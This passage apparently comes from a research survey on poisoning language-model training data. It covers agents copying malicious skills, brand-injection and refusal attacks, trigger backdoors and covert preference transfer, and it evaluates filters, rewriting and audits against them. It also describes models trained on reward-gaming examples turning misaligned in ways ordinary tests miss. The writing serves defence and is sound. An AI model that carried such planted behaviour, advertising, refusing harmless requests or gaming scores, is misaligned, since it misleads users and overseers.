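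The formula also shows that an infection will not sustain itself if the search tool never retrieves the copies, even if the agent copies every malicious skill it sees. A low $q$ has the same role here as the shortage of relevant queries in the experiments of Liang and colleagues.

### How well the account fits the agents

Wu and colleagues tested the account with six models. They added eight malicious skills to a library of 232 ordinary ones and gave each agent 153 programming tasks per round. They removed the planted skills after the initial round, so any later malicious code could come only from copies the agent had written. They also replaced up to half of the library with new skills after each round.

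The table compares the value of $\rho$ estimated from the initial round with the observed growth per round over the next five rounds. The last column gives the share of tasks on which the agent wrote an infected skill in round five, divided by the share in the initial round.

| Model | Predicted $\rho$ | Observed growth per round | Final share relative to initial share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.33 | 1.15 | 1.97 |
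| Devstral-Small-2 | 6.55 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 5.51 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 4.44 | 1.04 | 1.19 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 1.78 | 0.50 | 0.03 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 | 0.87 | 0.50 |

The infection persisted in some agents without its original source. By the fifth round, long after the planted skills were gone, Qwen3 was writing infected skills on 68% of tasks. But the numerical predictions were poor. Every predicted value is above 1, so the infection should have grown in all six agents, but it grew in only two. The paper describes the overestimate as roughly tenfold, but the figures in the table give factors between 1.5 and 12, and only DeepSeek's is above ten. The predicted order is also wrong for DeepSeek and Devstral.

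The main flaw is in the estimate of $q$. The researchers measured it by adding one infected skill at a time to the original library, but in the real library all the new skills compete for the same five places. There, the search tool retrieved none of DeepSeek's infected skills during the five later rounds, even though DeepSeek had copied malicious code from retrieved skills more often than any other model in the paper's main single-round test. DeepSeek's skills were closely tailored to particular tasks, while Qwen3 wrote general-purpose tools that matched many tasks and were retrieved repeatedly.

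When the search tool retrieved an agent's own infected skills, the agent copied them 1.01 to 1.44 times as readily as the planted originals, so repeated copying did not weaken the infection.

The infection also spread further when the pipeline relied more on its own recent output. In a version where the planted skills stayed in the library, the researchers varied how much of the rest they replaced with DeepSeek's new skills each round. At 25%, the infection returned to its starting level. At 50%, it levelled off at about 53% of tasks, and at 75%, it had reached 60.1% after five rounds and was still rising.

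### Why training data has no fixed reproduction number

When applied to training data, the branching process is only an analogy, because a poisoned example has no identifiable copies. Training combines it with thousands of other examples into one set of parameters, and usually nobody can tell which example led to a given answer. In a skill library, by contrast, copies can be identified because the agent reads a particular program and reproduces part of it.

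A researcher could still divide the infection rate of the new data by the poison ratio of the old and call the result a reproduction number, but it would not stay constant across generations. In the experiments by Chaudhari and colleagues, it is about 138 for the teacher (69.2% divided by 0.5%) and about 1.06 for the student (73.6% divided by 69.2%). It could not stay at 138, because no more than 100% of answers can contain an advertisement. The number also depends on the queries. On tasks new to both models, the teacher's number falls to about 11.

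The relationship may not be a simple multiplication at low levels either. In Souly and colleagues' pre-training experiments, 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor and 100 did not. If a similar threshold applies to later generations, a small remainder of poison would disappear at the next step instead of shrinking by a constant factor. Neither Liang and colleagues nor Chaudhari and colleagues tested where such a threshold might lie for data written by a poisoned model.

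In both experiments, the new models also trained only on answers from one poisoned model, whereas developers commonly mix several sources. If a developer took a tenth of a dataset from that model and the rest from clean sources, the share of planted answers would fall to a tenth of its level in the experiments. Adding clean data would probably weaken an untriggered habit such as AutoPoison's more than a triggered one.

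## Filtering and rewriting the data before training

A developer who distrusts a dataset can delete suspicious examples, have a model rewrite every example, or add clean data. Filters are good at finding strange strings and bad answers, and rewriting destroys many triggers, but neither works well against a fluent answer that mentions a brand. In one experiment, the poison survived a filter that was given a full description of the attack. Adding clean data can weaken or strengthen the poison, depending on whether the clean examples contain the trigger.

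### Perplexity filters

The simplest filter measures each response's perplexity, or how badly a language model predicts it, and deletes responses above a threshold. This works when the poison contains rare strings or broken grammar. AutoPoison's fluent injections score only slightly above clean answers, and its refusals score below them. A threshold low enough to remove the refusals would also remove much of the clean data.

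Averaging perplexity over a whole response can also hide a short, odd passage in a long answer. Liang and colleagues therefore built a detector that averages perplexity over a window of a few tokens, slides the window along the response and flags abrupt changes. They tested it on their Virus Infection Attack, which plants text inside answers to unrelated questions.

| Planted text | Flagged with a 3-token window | Flagged with a 7-token window |
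|---|---|---|
| None (clean examples) | 13.6% | 4.8% |
| At a random position | 87.2% | 40.8% |
| At a selected position | 45.6% | 19.6% |
| At a selected position, with linking text written by a model | 29.2% | 11.6% |

With the shorter window, the detector was 86.8% accurate on randomly placed text in a test where half the examples contained poison. Real datasets would contain far less. If 2% of a 52,000-example dataset were poisoned, the detector would flag about 907 of the 1,040 poisoned examples along with 6,900 clean ones, so only about one in nine flagged examples would be poisoned.

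Deleting all the flagged examples might still be worthwhile, since it would cut the poison ratio from 2% to 0.3%. Against the text with model-written links, the same loss of clean data would only lower the ratio to 1.6%. The paper's text gives the share of clean examples flagged as about 10%, lower than the 13.6% in its table.

AutoPoison would probably be even harder for this detector to catch. Its oracle writes the whole response from a prompt that includes the brand name, so there is no boundary between original and inserted text. This appears to be untested in published work.

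Another filter removes examples with high training loss. A response's average loss per token is the logarithm of its perplexity under the model being trained, so this filter also removes text that the model predicts badly. Wan and colleagues proposed it in 2023, reasoning that models learn ordinary tasks faster than the poison. That reasoning suits their poison because much of it had plainly wrong answers.

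*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025), however, found that the loss filter removed planted refusals only about as well as random deletion would. The test used 10,000 examples, of which 1% were refusals planted to make Llama-7B unhelpful on chosen subjects. Deleting the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison. The paper's explanation is that a safety-trained model has already learned to refuse, so refusals are easy for it to learn.

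### Outliers and word counts

Other filters look for examples that differ from the rest of the dataset. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three such anomaly detectors on poison meant to extract a company's private data. It ran each one on the instructions alone, the responses alone and the two together, and had a language model judge the quality of every example. Most of these configurations found no poisoned examples. The poison consisted of ordinary-looking, on-topic pairs, so it differed little from the rest of the data.

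A word-frequency filter is cruder but may suit content injection better. It compares how often each word appears in the suspect data and in a reference dataset, then flags examples with overrepresented words. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, it flagged every example containing the planted word "BadMagick" and 3.6% of a clean dataset.

A developer would not need to know the attacker's brand in advance. If 1% of GPT-4-LLM were poisoned, up to 520 extra answers would mention McDonald's, which should stand out against almost any reference. This is an inference from the size of the dataset, as no one appears to have published a test of the filter on AutoPoison.

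A word filter would have more trouble catching poison with fewer examples or more varied planted words. In PoisonForge, Sun and colleagues used only ten poisoned examples per dataset, and in one version the planted word could be any member of a category, such as any country in Central America. A single country might then appear too rarely to look suspicious. The filter also needs a clean, reasonably similar reference dataset, or it will flag words that are common for innocent reasons.

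### Quality filters and model judges

A quality filter uses a language model to score each example and keeps those with high scores. It can remove a poisoned example without recognising the poison if the answer is poor. Refusals of harmless requests are therefore easier to filter out than brand mentions, which barely lowered an answer's score in GPT-4's ratings of AutoPoison.

Yan and colleagues built a quality filter to catch the mismatch that virtual prompt injection creates between instruction and response. ChatGPT rated every example from 0 to 5 for accuracy, and the filter dropped those below a cut-off. Poisoned examples made up 1% of the data before filtering.

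The table lists the result for each planted opinion alongside a second measurement from the same paper, the drop in GPT-4's rating (on a ten-point scale) when the oracle answered test questions with the virtual prompt explicitly included in its input.

| Planted opinion | Drop in the oracle's rating | Poison ratio after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 2.4 | 0.03% |
| Negative about Joe Biden | 2.1 | 0.15% |
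| Positive about OpenAI | 1.1 | 0.13% |
| Negative about abortion | 0.8 | 0.70% |
| Positive about abortion | 0.6 | 0.90% |
| Positive about Joe Biden | 0.6 | 1.14% |

The filter worked when the poisoning made the answers worse. It removed nearly all of the hostile text about OpenAI and cut the planted line of Python code to 0.07% of the data. Praise for Biden did little harm to the answers, so the filter removed poisoned and clean examples at similar rates, about 80% and 82%, which slightly raised the share of poisoned examples.

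After filtering, four of the seven attacks had no more effect than openly giving a clean model the same prompt. The other three became weaker, including the praise for Biden. The poisoned examples for that attack made up a larger share of the data than before, but their number had fallen from 520 to about 106, and the number may matter more than the share when an attack is tied to a topic.

The filter kept only about 9,200 of 52,002 examples. Removing this much data need not ruin the model, since the rating prompt and cut-off came from AlpaGasus, a method for training a better Alpaca on less data. A developer who already wants a small, high-quality dataset may get some protection from filtering they would do anyway. Someone who needs broad coverage of unusual tasks would lose more.

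If the pattern in the table holds for AutoPoison, a quality filter would remove most of its refusals and leave most of its advertisements. GPT-4 penalised a mention of McDonald's much less than the praise of Biden that got through the filter. No published experiment appears to have tested this prediction directly.

A judge can also look for suspicious themes instead of low quality. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 examples, list anything odd and then remove examples that matched the list. It found all of the "BadMagick" poison and wrongly removed 6.0% of the other examples in that dataset. It also removed 7.8% of a separate clean dataset.

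This approach seems better suited to detecting brand mentions, since a judge that reads many answers together can pick out a repeated name that would look harmless in a single answer. At a 1% poison ratio, though, a sample of 1,000 answers would contain only about ten mentions.

### Rewriting every example

A developer who rewrites the training data doesn't have to decide which examples are poisoned. In *Be Kind, Rewrite*, Halloran and Bhatt (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter model rewrite every training example, with instructions to remove malicious content. For each example, a search tool retrieved the three most similar texts from UltraFeedback, a public dataset the researchers treated as benign, to show the model what a harmless example on the same subject looks like. Halloran and Bhatt call this open-book rewriting, and they call the same procedure without the retrieved texts closed-book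 rewriting.

They also give a proof that the retrieved texts help. It treats the rewriter as being in one of two states, benign ($B$) or malicious ($M$). Let $c^-$ be its prompt without the retrieved texts $b_1, \dots, b_k$, and $c^+$ the prompt with them. Bayes' theorem then gives

$$\frac{p(B \mid c^+)}{p(M \mid c^+)} = \frac{p(b_{1:k} \mid B)}{p(b_{1:k} \mid M)} \cdot \frac{p(B \mid c^-)}{p(M \mid c^-)}$$

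If benign texts are more probable in the benign state, the first factor on the right is greater than 1 and the odds of a benign rewrite increase. The proof assumes this condition holds because the texts come from a benign corpus. It also does not show how large the improvement is, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

The main experiment covered five backdoor attacks on four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The attacks made a model obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Each training set had 800 examples, half of them poisoned. The running times below are for one attack on the largest model and include every step from rewriting to testing.

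| Defence | Average attack success rate | Running time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 |
| Plain paraphrasing | 41.0% | 6.4 |
| Closed-book rewriting | 40.2% | 5.3 |
| Open-book rewriting | 30.7% | 6.5 |
| CleanGen, which screens the trained model's words as it writes | 49.0% | 33.7 |

Even plain paraphrasing cut the attacks' success rate by almost half. The triggers included "BadMagic" and phrases placed awkwardly at the start of a request, which a paraphrase can easily drop or change. Open-book rewriting did better on every model, but on average nearly a third of the attacks still succeeded.

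Rewriting removes no examples, but it could damage clean ones. Halloran and Bhatt checked for this by rewriting LIMA, a clean instruction dataset, and training the four models on the result. No model's average over seven standard tests fell with open-book rewriting. Most of those tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they may not reveal a loss of detail or style in longer answers.

A second experiment used no trigger, which makes it more similar to AutoPoison. The training set contained 5,000 examples, 2% of them harmful, and the attack aimed to make the models comply with harmful requests in general. Average compliance across the four models rose from 13.1% before the attack to 69.1% after it. Plain paraphrasing lowered it only to 61.9%, while open-book rewriting lowered it to 31.1%.

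Paraphrasing is meant to preserve meaning, and here the poison was in the meaning of the text. This may explain why some planted claims survived paraphrasing in the tests by Graf and colleagues. A rewriter instructed to look for manipulation might have removed more of them.

It is not known whether open-book rewriting would remove an advertisement. Its instructions are to remove false information, manipulation and propaganda, among other things. The rewriter would have to identify a claim as false, or classify a passing mention of a hamburger chain as manipulation. The retrieved examples might help by providing similar answers that don't mention one. Halloran and Bhatt measured only obedience to harmful requests, which are much easier to recognise.

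A more thorough option for AutoPoison is to discard every response and have a trusted model answer the instructions again. Because the instructions are clean, nothing the attacker wrote would remain. Yan and colleagues mention this idea but did not test it, because changing the oracle may greatly change the quality of the data. Regenerating the responses would also defeat the purpose of using a dataset for its answers, and the developer would still have to trust an oracle.

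### Poison with no visible content

All of these defences depend on something in the text that a filter can find or a rewriter can change. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which there is apparently nothing to find. A teacher model told to love cats continues lists of numbers, and a filter removes every answer that contains anything except numbers. A student model trained on the remaining lists may then name the cat as its favourite animal.

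The effect is fragile, at least in open models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with 10,000 lists per dataset and varied the LoRA rank, which sets how many weights the training adds. In the wolf runs, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned the animal in 8.9% of its answers before training, 50.4% after training at rank 32, and 10.3% after training at rank 512.

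The effect peaked at other ranks for other animals, did not appear at any rank for the dolphin, and disappeared with full training. It also depended on the training context. When Nief and colleagues left out the system prompt used in training, the rank-32 student mentioned wolves in only 12.9% of its answers.

This version therefore seems to pose little risk to a developer who trains all of a model's weights. However, the original experiments also found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, using a fine-tuning service whose methods OpenAI does not disclose, so nobody outside the company can check whether the same explanation applies to those models.

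Nief and colleagues also mention earlier work in which the effect was eliminated by leaving out of training the tokens on which the teacher and the student made different predictions. To find these tokens, a developer would need access to the teacher, which a dataset's buyer normally lacks.

Subliminal learning mostly fails when the teacher and the student are built on different models. Phantom Transfer, the attack by Draganov and colleagues, still works in that case. Data written by Gemma-3 changed GPT-4.1's preferences. The dataset pairs Alpaca instructions with very short answers, such as "A software intermediary" for a request to explain what an API is. The answers contain no obvious reference to the target, yet models trained on them name it as their favourite when asked about religions, leaders or countries.

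The researchers tested 11 data-level measures, including a control that deleted 10% of the data at random. In the most demanding filter test, they told GPT-5.1-mini the target, how the attack worked and which model had written the data, and gave it examples. This judge flagged between 1.4% and 5.8% of the poisoned answers. The less informed judge had flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so these rates don't show that the judge was detecting the poison. One answer it removed from the dataset favouring the United Kingdom listed "bin liners" among the things people forget to buy for a party.

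The same informed judge caught every poisoned example in datasets from two other attacks, one designed to give a model Hitler's persona and one about Israeli dishes. Word counts had found none of the poisoned examples in the Israeli dishes dataset. The judge's failure on Phantom Transfer is therefore hard to attribute to a lack of ability.

The next table shows how often GPT-4.1 Mini named the target after training on the defended data. Models trained on clean data almost never named it.

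| Defence | Catholicism | Ronald Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random deletion of 10% | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word counts, with a clean version of the data as reference | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
| Judge with a description of the attack | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Isolation Forest, an outlier detector | 50% | 68% | 76% | 32% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |
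| Paraphrase of every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |

The paper describes the reductions from the judge and from paraphrasing as marginal. That understates the effect of paraphrasing, which cut mentions of Reagan from 78% to 24% and of Stalin from 59% to 22%. Paraphrasing was less effective with the full-size GPT-4.1, where mentions of Reagan fell only from 80% to 60%. Each figure is based on about 50 questions, so differences of around ten points may be due to chance.

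The classifier stopped the Stalin attack completely and weakened two of the others. But it learned from labelled samples of the same four datasets, so a real defender could hardly train one like it.

Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn during pre-training to associate subtle patterns of wording with particular subjects. A teacher model that favors a subject might leave such a pattern across thousands of answers without making any single answer suspicious. This would explain why open-ended requests, which allow more choice of words, transmit the preference better than factual ones. The researchers have not identified the patterns, and they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice anything.

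Phantom Transfer used a much larger share of poisoned data than AutoPoison, which used at most 10%. Its main datasets were entirely poisoned, and a version with a trigger, which also survived the judge and the paraphrase, was half poisoned. The attack's strength depends on this share, so a developer who mixed such a dataset into a much larger clean one would probably weaken the attack considerably. Its success against filters also does not carry over to AutoPoison, whose brand name is visible in the text.

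### Adding clean data

Defenders can mix in clean data without identifying which examples are bad. Yan and colleagues tested this against virtual prompt injection by keeping the poisoned examples at 0.5% of the dataset and adding clean examples on the attacker's chosen topic.

| Clean on-topic examples, as a share of the data | Negative answers about Biden | Answers with the planted code |
|---|---|---|
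| About 0% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

For the code attack, the second row is the Alpaca data as published, which already contains 131 Python tasks, so ordinary coding data was protecting the model before any defense was added. Yan and colleagues point out that a developer can cover the popular programming languages with such data but could hardly anticipate every controversial subject.

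Clarke and colleagues found the opposite in their experiments with the user named Michael, which used the small models Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The results differ because of what the clean examples contained. Yan and colleagues added honest answers about Biden, which contradicted the poisoned examples by showing the trigger without the bad behaviour. The clean examples in the Michael experiments left the trigger out, which helped the model identify it.

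Longer training alone does not explain the effect. When Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on only the poisoned number lists, for as many steps as they used for the largest mixture, it never answered in German. With twenty times as many poisoned lists and still no clean data, it used German in at most 4.0% of its answers. Gemma's results were less consistent, and in one run with 100,000 poisoned lists it learned the behaviour without any clean data.

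Clean examples that closely matched the poison in task and format strengthened it most. Unrelated instruction data weakened the effect without eliminating it. Diluting a suspect dataset with more data of the same type may therefore be the wrong choice if the poison has a trigger.

Clarke and colleagues found a similar pattern in a more worrying setting. The poisoned examples showed an assistant gaming the scoring of small tasks, under a system prompt that told it to care only about passing. Trained on these alone, Qwen3-8B gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions about 7% of the time under that prompt, no more than before training. When it was trained instead on a dataset of the same size in which 80% of the examples were clean and used a normal prompt, the rate under the first prompt was 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt stayed near its original level, so an ordinary test would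 have missed the change.

The effect even appeared in a small image classifier. The researchers put a white patch on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. After training on these, the classifier identified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled pictures without the patch to the training data raised the rate to 60.5%.

These results undermine the sensible precaution of training a small model on a newly acquired dataset to see whether it misbehaves. In a series of runs with 30,000 number lists each, the model answered Michael in German 58.7% of the time when 30% of the lists were poisoned, but never when all of them were.

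## Auditing trained models and controlling what enters the generator

Poison that gets past the filters can still show up in the trained model's answers, but standard benchmarks are poor at detecting it. An audit published in October 2026 compares a model with the one it was tuned from. It detects most of the successful attacks that target a single kind of task, but would probably miss AutoPoison. Developers can also control what the oracle model reads. Official guidance supports this in general terms, but hardly anyone has tested it on generated data.

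### What ordinary benchmarks miss

*On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* compared clean and poisoned versions of the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model on three standard tests. TruthfulQA tests whether a model can pick out true statements, MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and in MT-Bench a stronger model rates written answers out of ten. The poisoned models below were trained on data in which 10% of the examples were poisoned.

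| Model | TruthfulQA | MMLU | MT-Bench (GPT-4 as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 25.2% | 25.39% | 2.03 |
| Content injection | 26.3% | 25.36% | 2.14 |
| Over-refusal | 25.6% | 25.36% | 2.14 |

The clean model scored 25.39% on MMLU, about what guessing earns on four-option questions, so poisoning could hardly lower the score. The researchers found no significant drop and took this as a sign that the attack is stealthy, but the result is weak evidence for that.

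MT-Bench has a similar problem. The model that had learned to refuse scored slightly higher than the clean one, which is hard to explain unless the judge also rated the clean model's answers very low. GPT-4 gave the oracle's own refusals much lower scores, so a capable model that began refusing harmless questions would probably lose points.

In the multiple-choice tests, the model only chooses among answers that somebody else wrote, so it cannot generate text that mentions McDonald's. A better model would therefore not make these tests any more useful against content injection.

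In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) distinguishes availability poisoning, which makes a model worse in general, from targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs. Ordinary performance figures usually reveal availability poisoning, while targeted poisoning is "notoriously challenging" to defend against. AutoPoison's content injection fits neither category well because it affects answers on every subject but barely lowers their quality. It is therefore about as hard to detect from a benchmark score as a targeted attack.

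### Counting names, links and refusals

In a behavioural audit, the developer sends the same few hundred varied, harmless requests to the trained model and a clean reference model, then compares their answers.

Refusals are the easiest behaviour to check because the auditor already knows what to count. The refusal rates in the 2026 re-test of AutoPoison should stand out against almost any reference. Links are also fairly easy to check because a program can extract every web address. An address is worth investigating if it appears in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about dating and one about a recipe.

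Names are harder to detect. If a model mentions McDonald's in 4% of its answers, the lowest rate in the re-test, a hundred answers would contain about four mentions. An auditor who already suspected McDonald's would find these very suspicious in answers about grammar and history. Without that suspicion, the auditor has to compare every name and phrase in the answers, and some will recur for innocent reasons.

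*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measured how much a reference model helps detect poisoned models. It searched for phrases that a model repeated in most of its answers to one kind of request. Without a reference model, the search caught 107 of 108 poisoned models but raised false alarms on 28 of 30 clean ones. Excluding phrases that the reference model also used reduced the number caught to 64 and eliminated the false alarms.

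The ideal reference for comparison would be an otherwise identical model trained on a clean version of the suspect model's data. Developers seldom have one, since a developer with the clean data would have little reason to use the suspect data. They are more likely to have the base model from which the suspect model was tuned, but the two differ in everything the suspect model learned during tuning, most of which is legitimate.

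### How Localize-and-Detect works

Localize-and-Detect uses the base model as its reference. It is designed for attacks like those in PoisonForge, which tie a planted word to one kind of task. The auditor knows neither the task nor the word and has no access to the training data. The audit first tries to find the task, then the planted text.

1. The auditor prepares prompts for 141 kinds of task, up to 30 for each. The base model continues each prompt for up to 64 tokens.
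2. Both models read each prompt with its continuation. At every position in the continuation, the auditor records the probabilities that each model gives to the possible next tokens and measures how far the two sets of probabilities differ.
3. The auditor averages these differences for each task and keeps the three tasks with the largest averages.
4. For each of those tasks, both models write 90 responses. The auditor looks for strings of one to six words that recur in the tuned model's responses, never occur in the base model's, and contain something new rather than words copied from the prompt. If one such string appears in at least 60% of the tuned model's responses, the audit reports poisoning.

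The measure in step 2 is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities and $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ is their average, it is

$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

where $i$ runs over the possible tokens. $D$ is zero when the models agree exactly and grows as they diverge. Because both models read identical text, any difference must come from the tuning.

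Harmless tuning also causes large differences, so a large difference does not by itself indicate poison. In the main test, the poisoned task ranked first for only 12 of 108 models, although it was in the top three for 73. For the other 96 models, one of the same two harmless tasks always ranked first.

The shortlist still matters, because each extra task makes the second stage more likely to flag a harmless phrase. When Sun and colleagues ran that stage on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of 30 clean models and identified the correct task for only 16 of the 108 poisoned models.

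### What the audit caught

The 108 models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each trained on 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and 10, 30 or 50 poisoned examples from another task. When the researchers gave the second stage the correct task, it detected 64 of the models. The full audit, which had to find the task itself, identified the correct task for 56, 55 and 53 models in three runs. In each run, it also flagged the same one of 30 clean models, which had picked up a habit of writing "make sure" when it summarised dialogues.

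The detection rate of about half includes many attacks that barely worked. In 55 of the 108 models, the planted text appeared in fewer than 60% of responses on the target task. The full audit named the right task for 45 of the 53 stronger attacks.

The researchers used 60% both as the audit's threshold and as their definition of a successful attack. For a fixed word or sentence, the audit therefore detects a successful attack almost by definition, as they acknowledge. The definition is also strict enough to count a brand name in 40% of a model's poems as a failed attack. An advertiser would be pleased with that result, and the audit might well miss it.

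The audit detected some models through unexpected clues. One model had learned to mention Central American countries in its poems, and Costa Rica appeared in 52% of them. The audit caught it through the word "shiny", which happened to be in three of its ten poisoned examples and appeared in 74% of its poems. But it missed models that put "birds" into their poems, because the base model writes about birds too.

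The range of tasks in the training data is a more serious limitation. The audit had named the right task for eight of 12 poisoned models, but when the researchers retrained those 12 with clean data from 40 or 100 tasks instead of 20, it did so for at most two. Extending the shortlist to ten tasks raised the number to eight again, but generating the responses took 3.3 times as much compute. The audit also named the right task for eight models when ordinary chat data replaced the 20 tasks. An auditor with a widely varied dataset may therefore need a longer shortlist, which led to false alarms on three of eight clean models in the main experiment.

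The list of candidate tasks must also include the poisoned one. When the researchers removed that task, the audit classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean.

Access to the models' internal workings did not help much. Comparing hidden states (the numbers a model computes as it reads) put the poisoned task in the top three for only 25 of the 108 models. An auditor using a commercial service may therefore be at little disadvantage if the service offers both models and reports probabilities. The five most likely tokens at each position were enough for the first stage.

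### Whether it would find poison without a trigger

Localize-and-Detect, Sun and colleagues' method, does not need a trigger phrase. Older tools try to reconstruct the phrase that sets off a backdoor, but when Sun and colleagues ran one on 18 of their poisoned models, it flagged none. Localize-and-Detect still has a similar requirement, because the planted text has to be concentrated in one kind of task.

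The audit would probably miss a model poisoned with AutoPoison. The first stage looks for a task that has changed more than the others, but AutoPoison changes answers to all kinds of request. The second stage requires a string to appear in 60% of responses, and no re-tested model mentioned McDonald's or refused nearly that often.

Lowering the threshold would not be enough, because one clean model produced a harmless string in 48.9% of its responses to a single task. A better adaptation, which nobody appears to have tried, might be to pool the responses to all 141 tasks and look for names that recur across unrelated ones. This would give far more weight to a hamburger chain named in poems, summaries and grammar corrections than to a phrase such as "make sure" in dialogue summaries.

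Virtual prompt injection, which ties the behaviour to a topic, is a closer match. In six of seven poisoned models, the first stage ranked the attacker's topic first among 14 groups of requests. Sun and colleagues did not run the second stage on these models. That stage would work better on a planted line of code, which is the same every time, than on a hostile tone, which a model can express in many ways.

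### Defensive poisoning

If an audit reveals a problem, the developer then has to repair or discard the model. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (Kim and Lee, 2026) proposes a repair that does not require detecting the attacker's backdoor first. The developer plants harmless backdoors and then trains the model to ignore them, in the hope that this will also remove the attacker's.

Kim and Lee used four defensive triggers, each a meaningless pair of letters, and paired each one with a fixed string of random words. Each pair replaced 1% of the training data. After ordinary instruction tuning on the mixture, the model went through a short second round on 128 clean examples, few enough for a person to read. For an instruction $x$ with a correct answer $y$, this round minimises

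$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{CE}(x,y) - \lambda \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_d)}{\pi_\theta(y_d \mid x_d)}\right)$$

Here $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual training loss, $x_d$ is the instruction with a defensive trigger added, $y_d$ is the string of random words and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to a response. The function $\sigma$ rises towards 1 as its input grows, and $\lambda$, set to 0.1, weights the second term. That term rewards the model for giving the correct answer a higher probability than the random words when the instruction contains a defensive trigger.

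This should affect the attacker's trigger only if the model handles it much as it handles the defensive ones. Kim and Lee found some evidence that it does. After the first round, both kinds of trigger shifted the model's internal state in partly overlapping directions, and defensive triggers sometimes set off the attacker's behaviour. But replacing a rare-token trigger with a harmless nonsense word produced nearly as much overlap, so part of the effect may be a general response to odd input.

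In the refusal experiments, the attacker poisoned 20% of Alpaca so that the model would refuse any request containing a trigger. The table shows the percentage of these requests that the model refused.

| Attacker's trigger | Llama-2-7B, undefended | Llama-2-7B, defended | Qwen3-8B, undefended | Qwen3-8B, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rare token | 87.6 | 1.8 | 42.2 | 0.0 |
| An unusual sentence structure | 87.2 | 1.8 | 88.5 | 1.8 |
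| A fixed sentence | 86.7 | 3.7 | 85.8 | 0.9 |
| The style of a GPT-4o paraphrase | 87.0 | 2.3 | 35.8 | 0.5 |

The defensive triggers seem essential. Training the poisoned Llama model on the 128 clean examples without them left refusal rates above 85% for three of the four triggers. But the defence may also suppress some reasonable refusals. The sentence-structure trigger garbles some requests, and even a Llama model trained without poisoned data refused 33.0% of them, while the defended model refused 1.8%.

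Defended models are less accurate in ordinary use than a clean model. Without any trigger, a clean Qwen3-8B answered 90.4% of test instructions correctly, and the defended models answered between 76.6% and 88.9%. Poisoning had already lowered the score, in one case to 58.3%, so a developer with badly poisoned data might still gain from the defence. Kim and Lee do not report what the defence does to a model whose data was clean all along, which is the likelier situation for most developers. The loss of accuracy is also uncertain because three of the four Qwen accuracy figures are identical to those in a separate experiment on rude answers, which suggests a possible copying error.

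The defence depends heavily on the number of defensive triggers, and with six instead of four it failed on the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. In the experiment on rude answers, a rare-token attack succeeded 7.3% of the time without any defence and 78.9% of the time with it. Kim and Lee suggest that the model had learned to treat any oddity as a cue for strange behaviour. They could see the failure because they knew the attacker's trigger, but a real developer would not know it and could make the model much more vulnerable without noticing.

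All the attacks in these experiments used a trigger, but AutoPoison has none for the defensive triggers to merge with. Li and colleagues classify over-refusal without a trigger separately from backdoors, as a drift in the model's general behaviour. They also found that defences built for one phase of fine-tuning rarely work against attacks from another phase. Defensive poisoning may therefore do little against AutoPoison, but this is untested.

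### Controls at the source

Developers who run their own pipelines can also try to keep poison out of the generation prompt. The main official advice is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency (NSA) wrote with the cybersecurity agency CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It covers AI data in general and does not discuss generation prompts, so the first three rows of the table extend its principles to them.

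| Control | Nearest official recommendation | Published test on poisoned generated data |
|---|---|---|
| Review the seed tasks | Verify data before using it | None known |
| Log the generation prompt with each response | Record where data came from and its path through the system | None known |
| Regenerate a sample of responses from clean prompts | Check data for statistical deviations | None known |
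| Sign datasets and check their hashes | Recommended directly | None known |

Reviewing seeds takes little work. Self-Instruct has 175, not many more than the 128 examples that Kim and Lee considered few enough to inspect by hand. Reviewers could start with the seeds in the fixed prompts for writing answers. They should catch hidden instructions and obvious advertising, but they are more likely to miss a question that merely assumes one product is the best. They also can't read every source document in a pipeline that uses millions of them.

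For web documents, NSA and its partners suggest relying on agreement between sources, for example by trusting an image's caption only if it appears on many websites. A pipeline could apply the same rule to factual claims, although it would lose facts that only one page reports. For Wikipedia, NSA and its partners advise using only snapshots that a trusted party has verified. They also suggest that the people who collect snapshots hold back new edits until someone has reviewed them.

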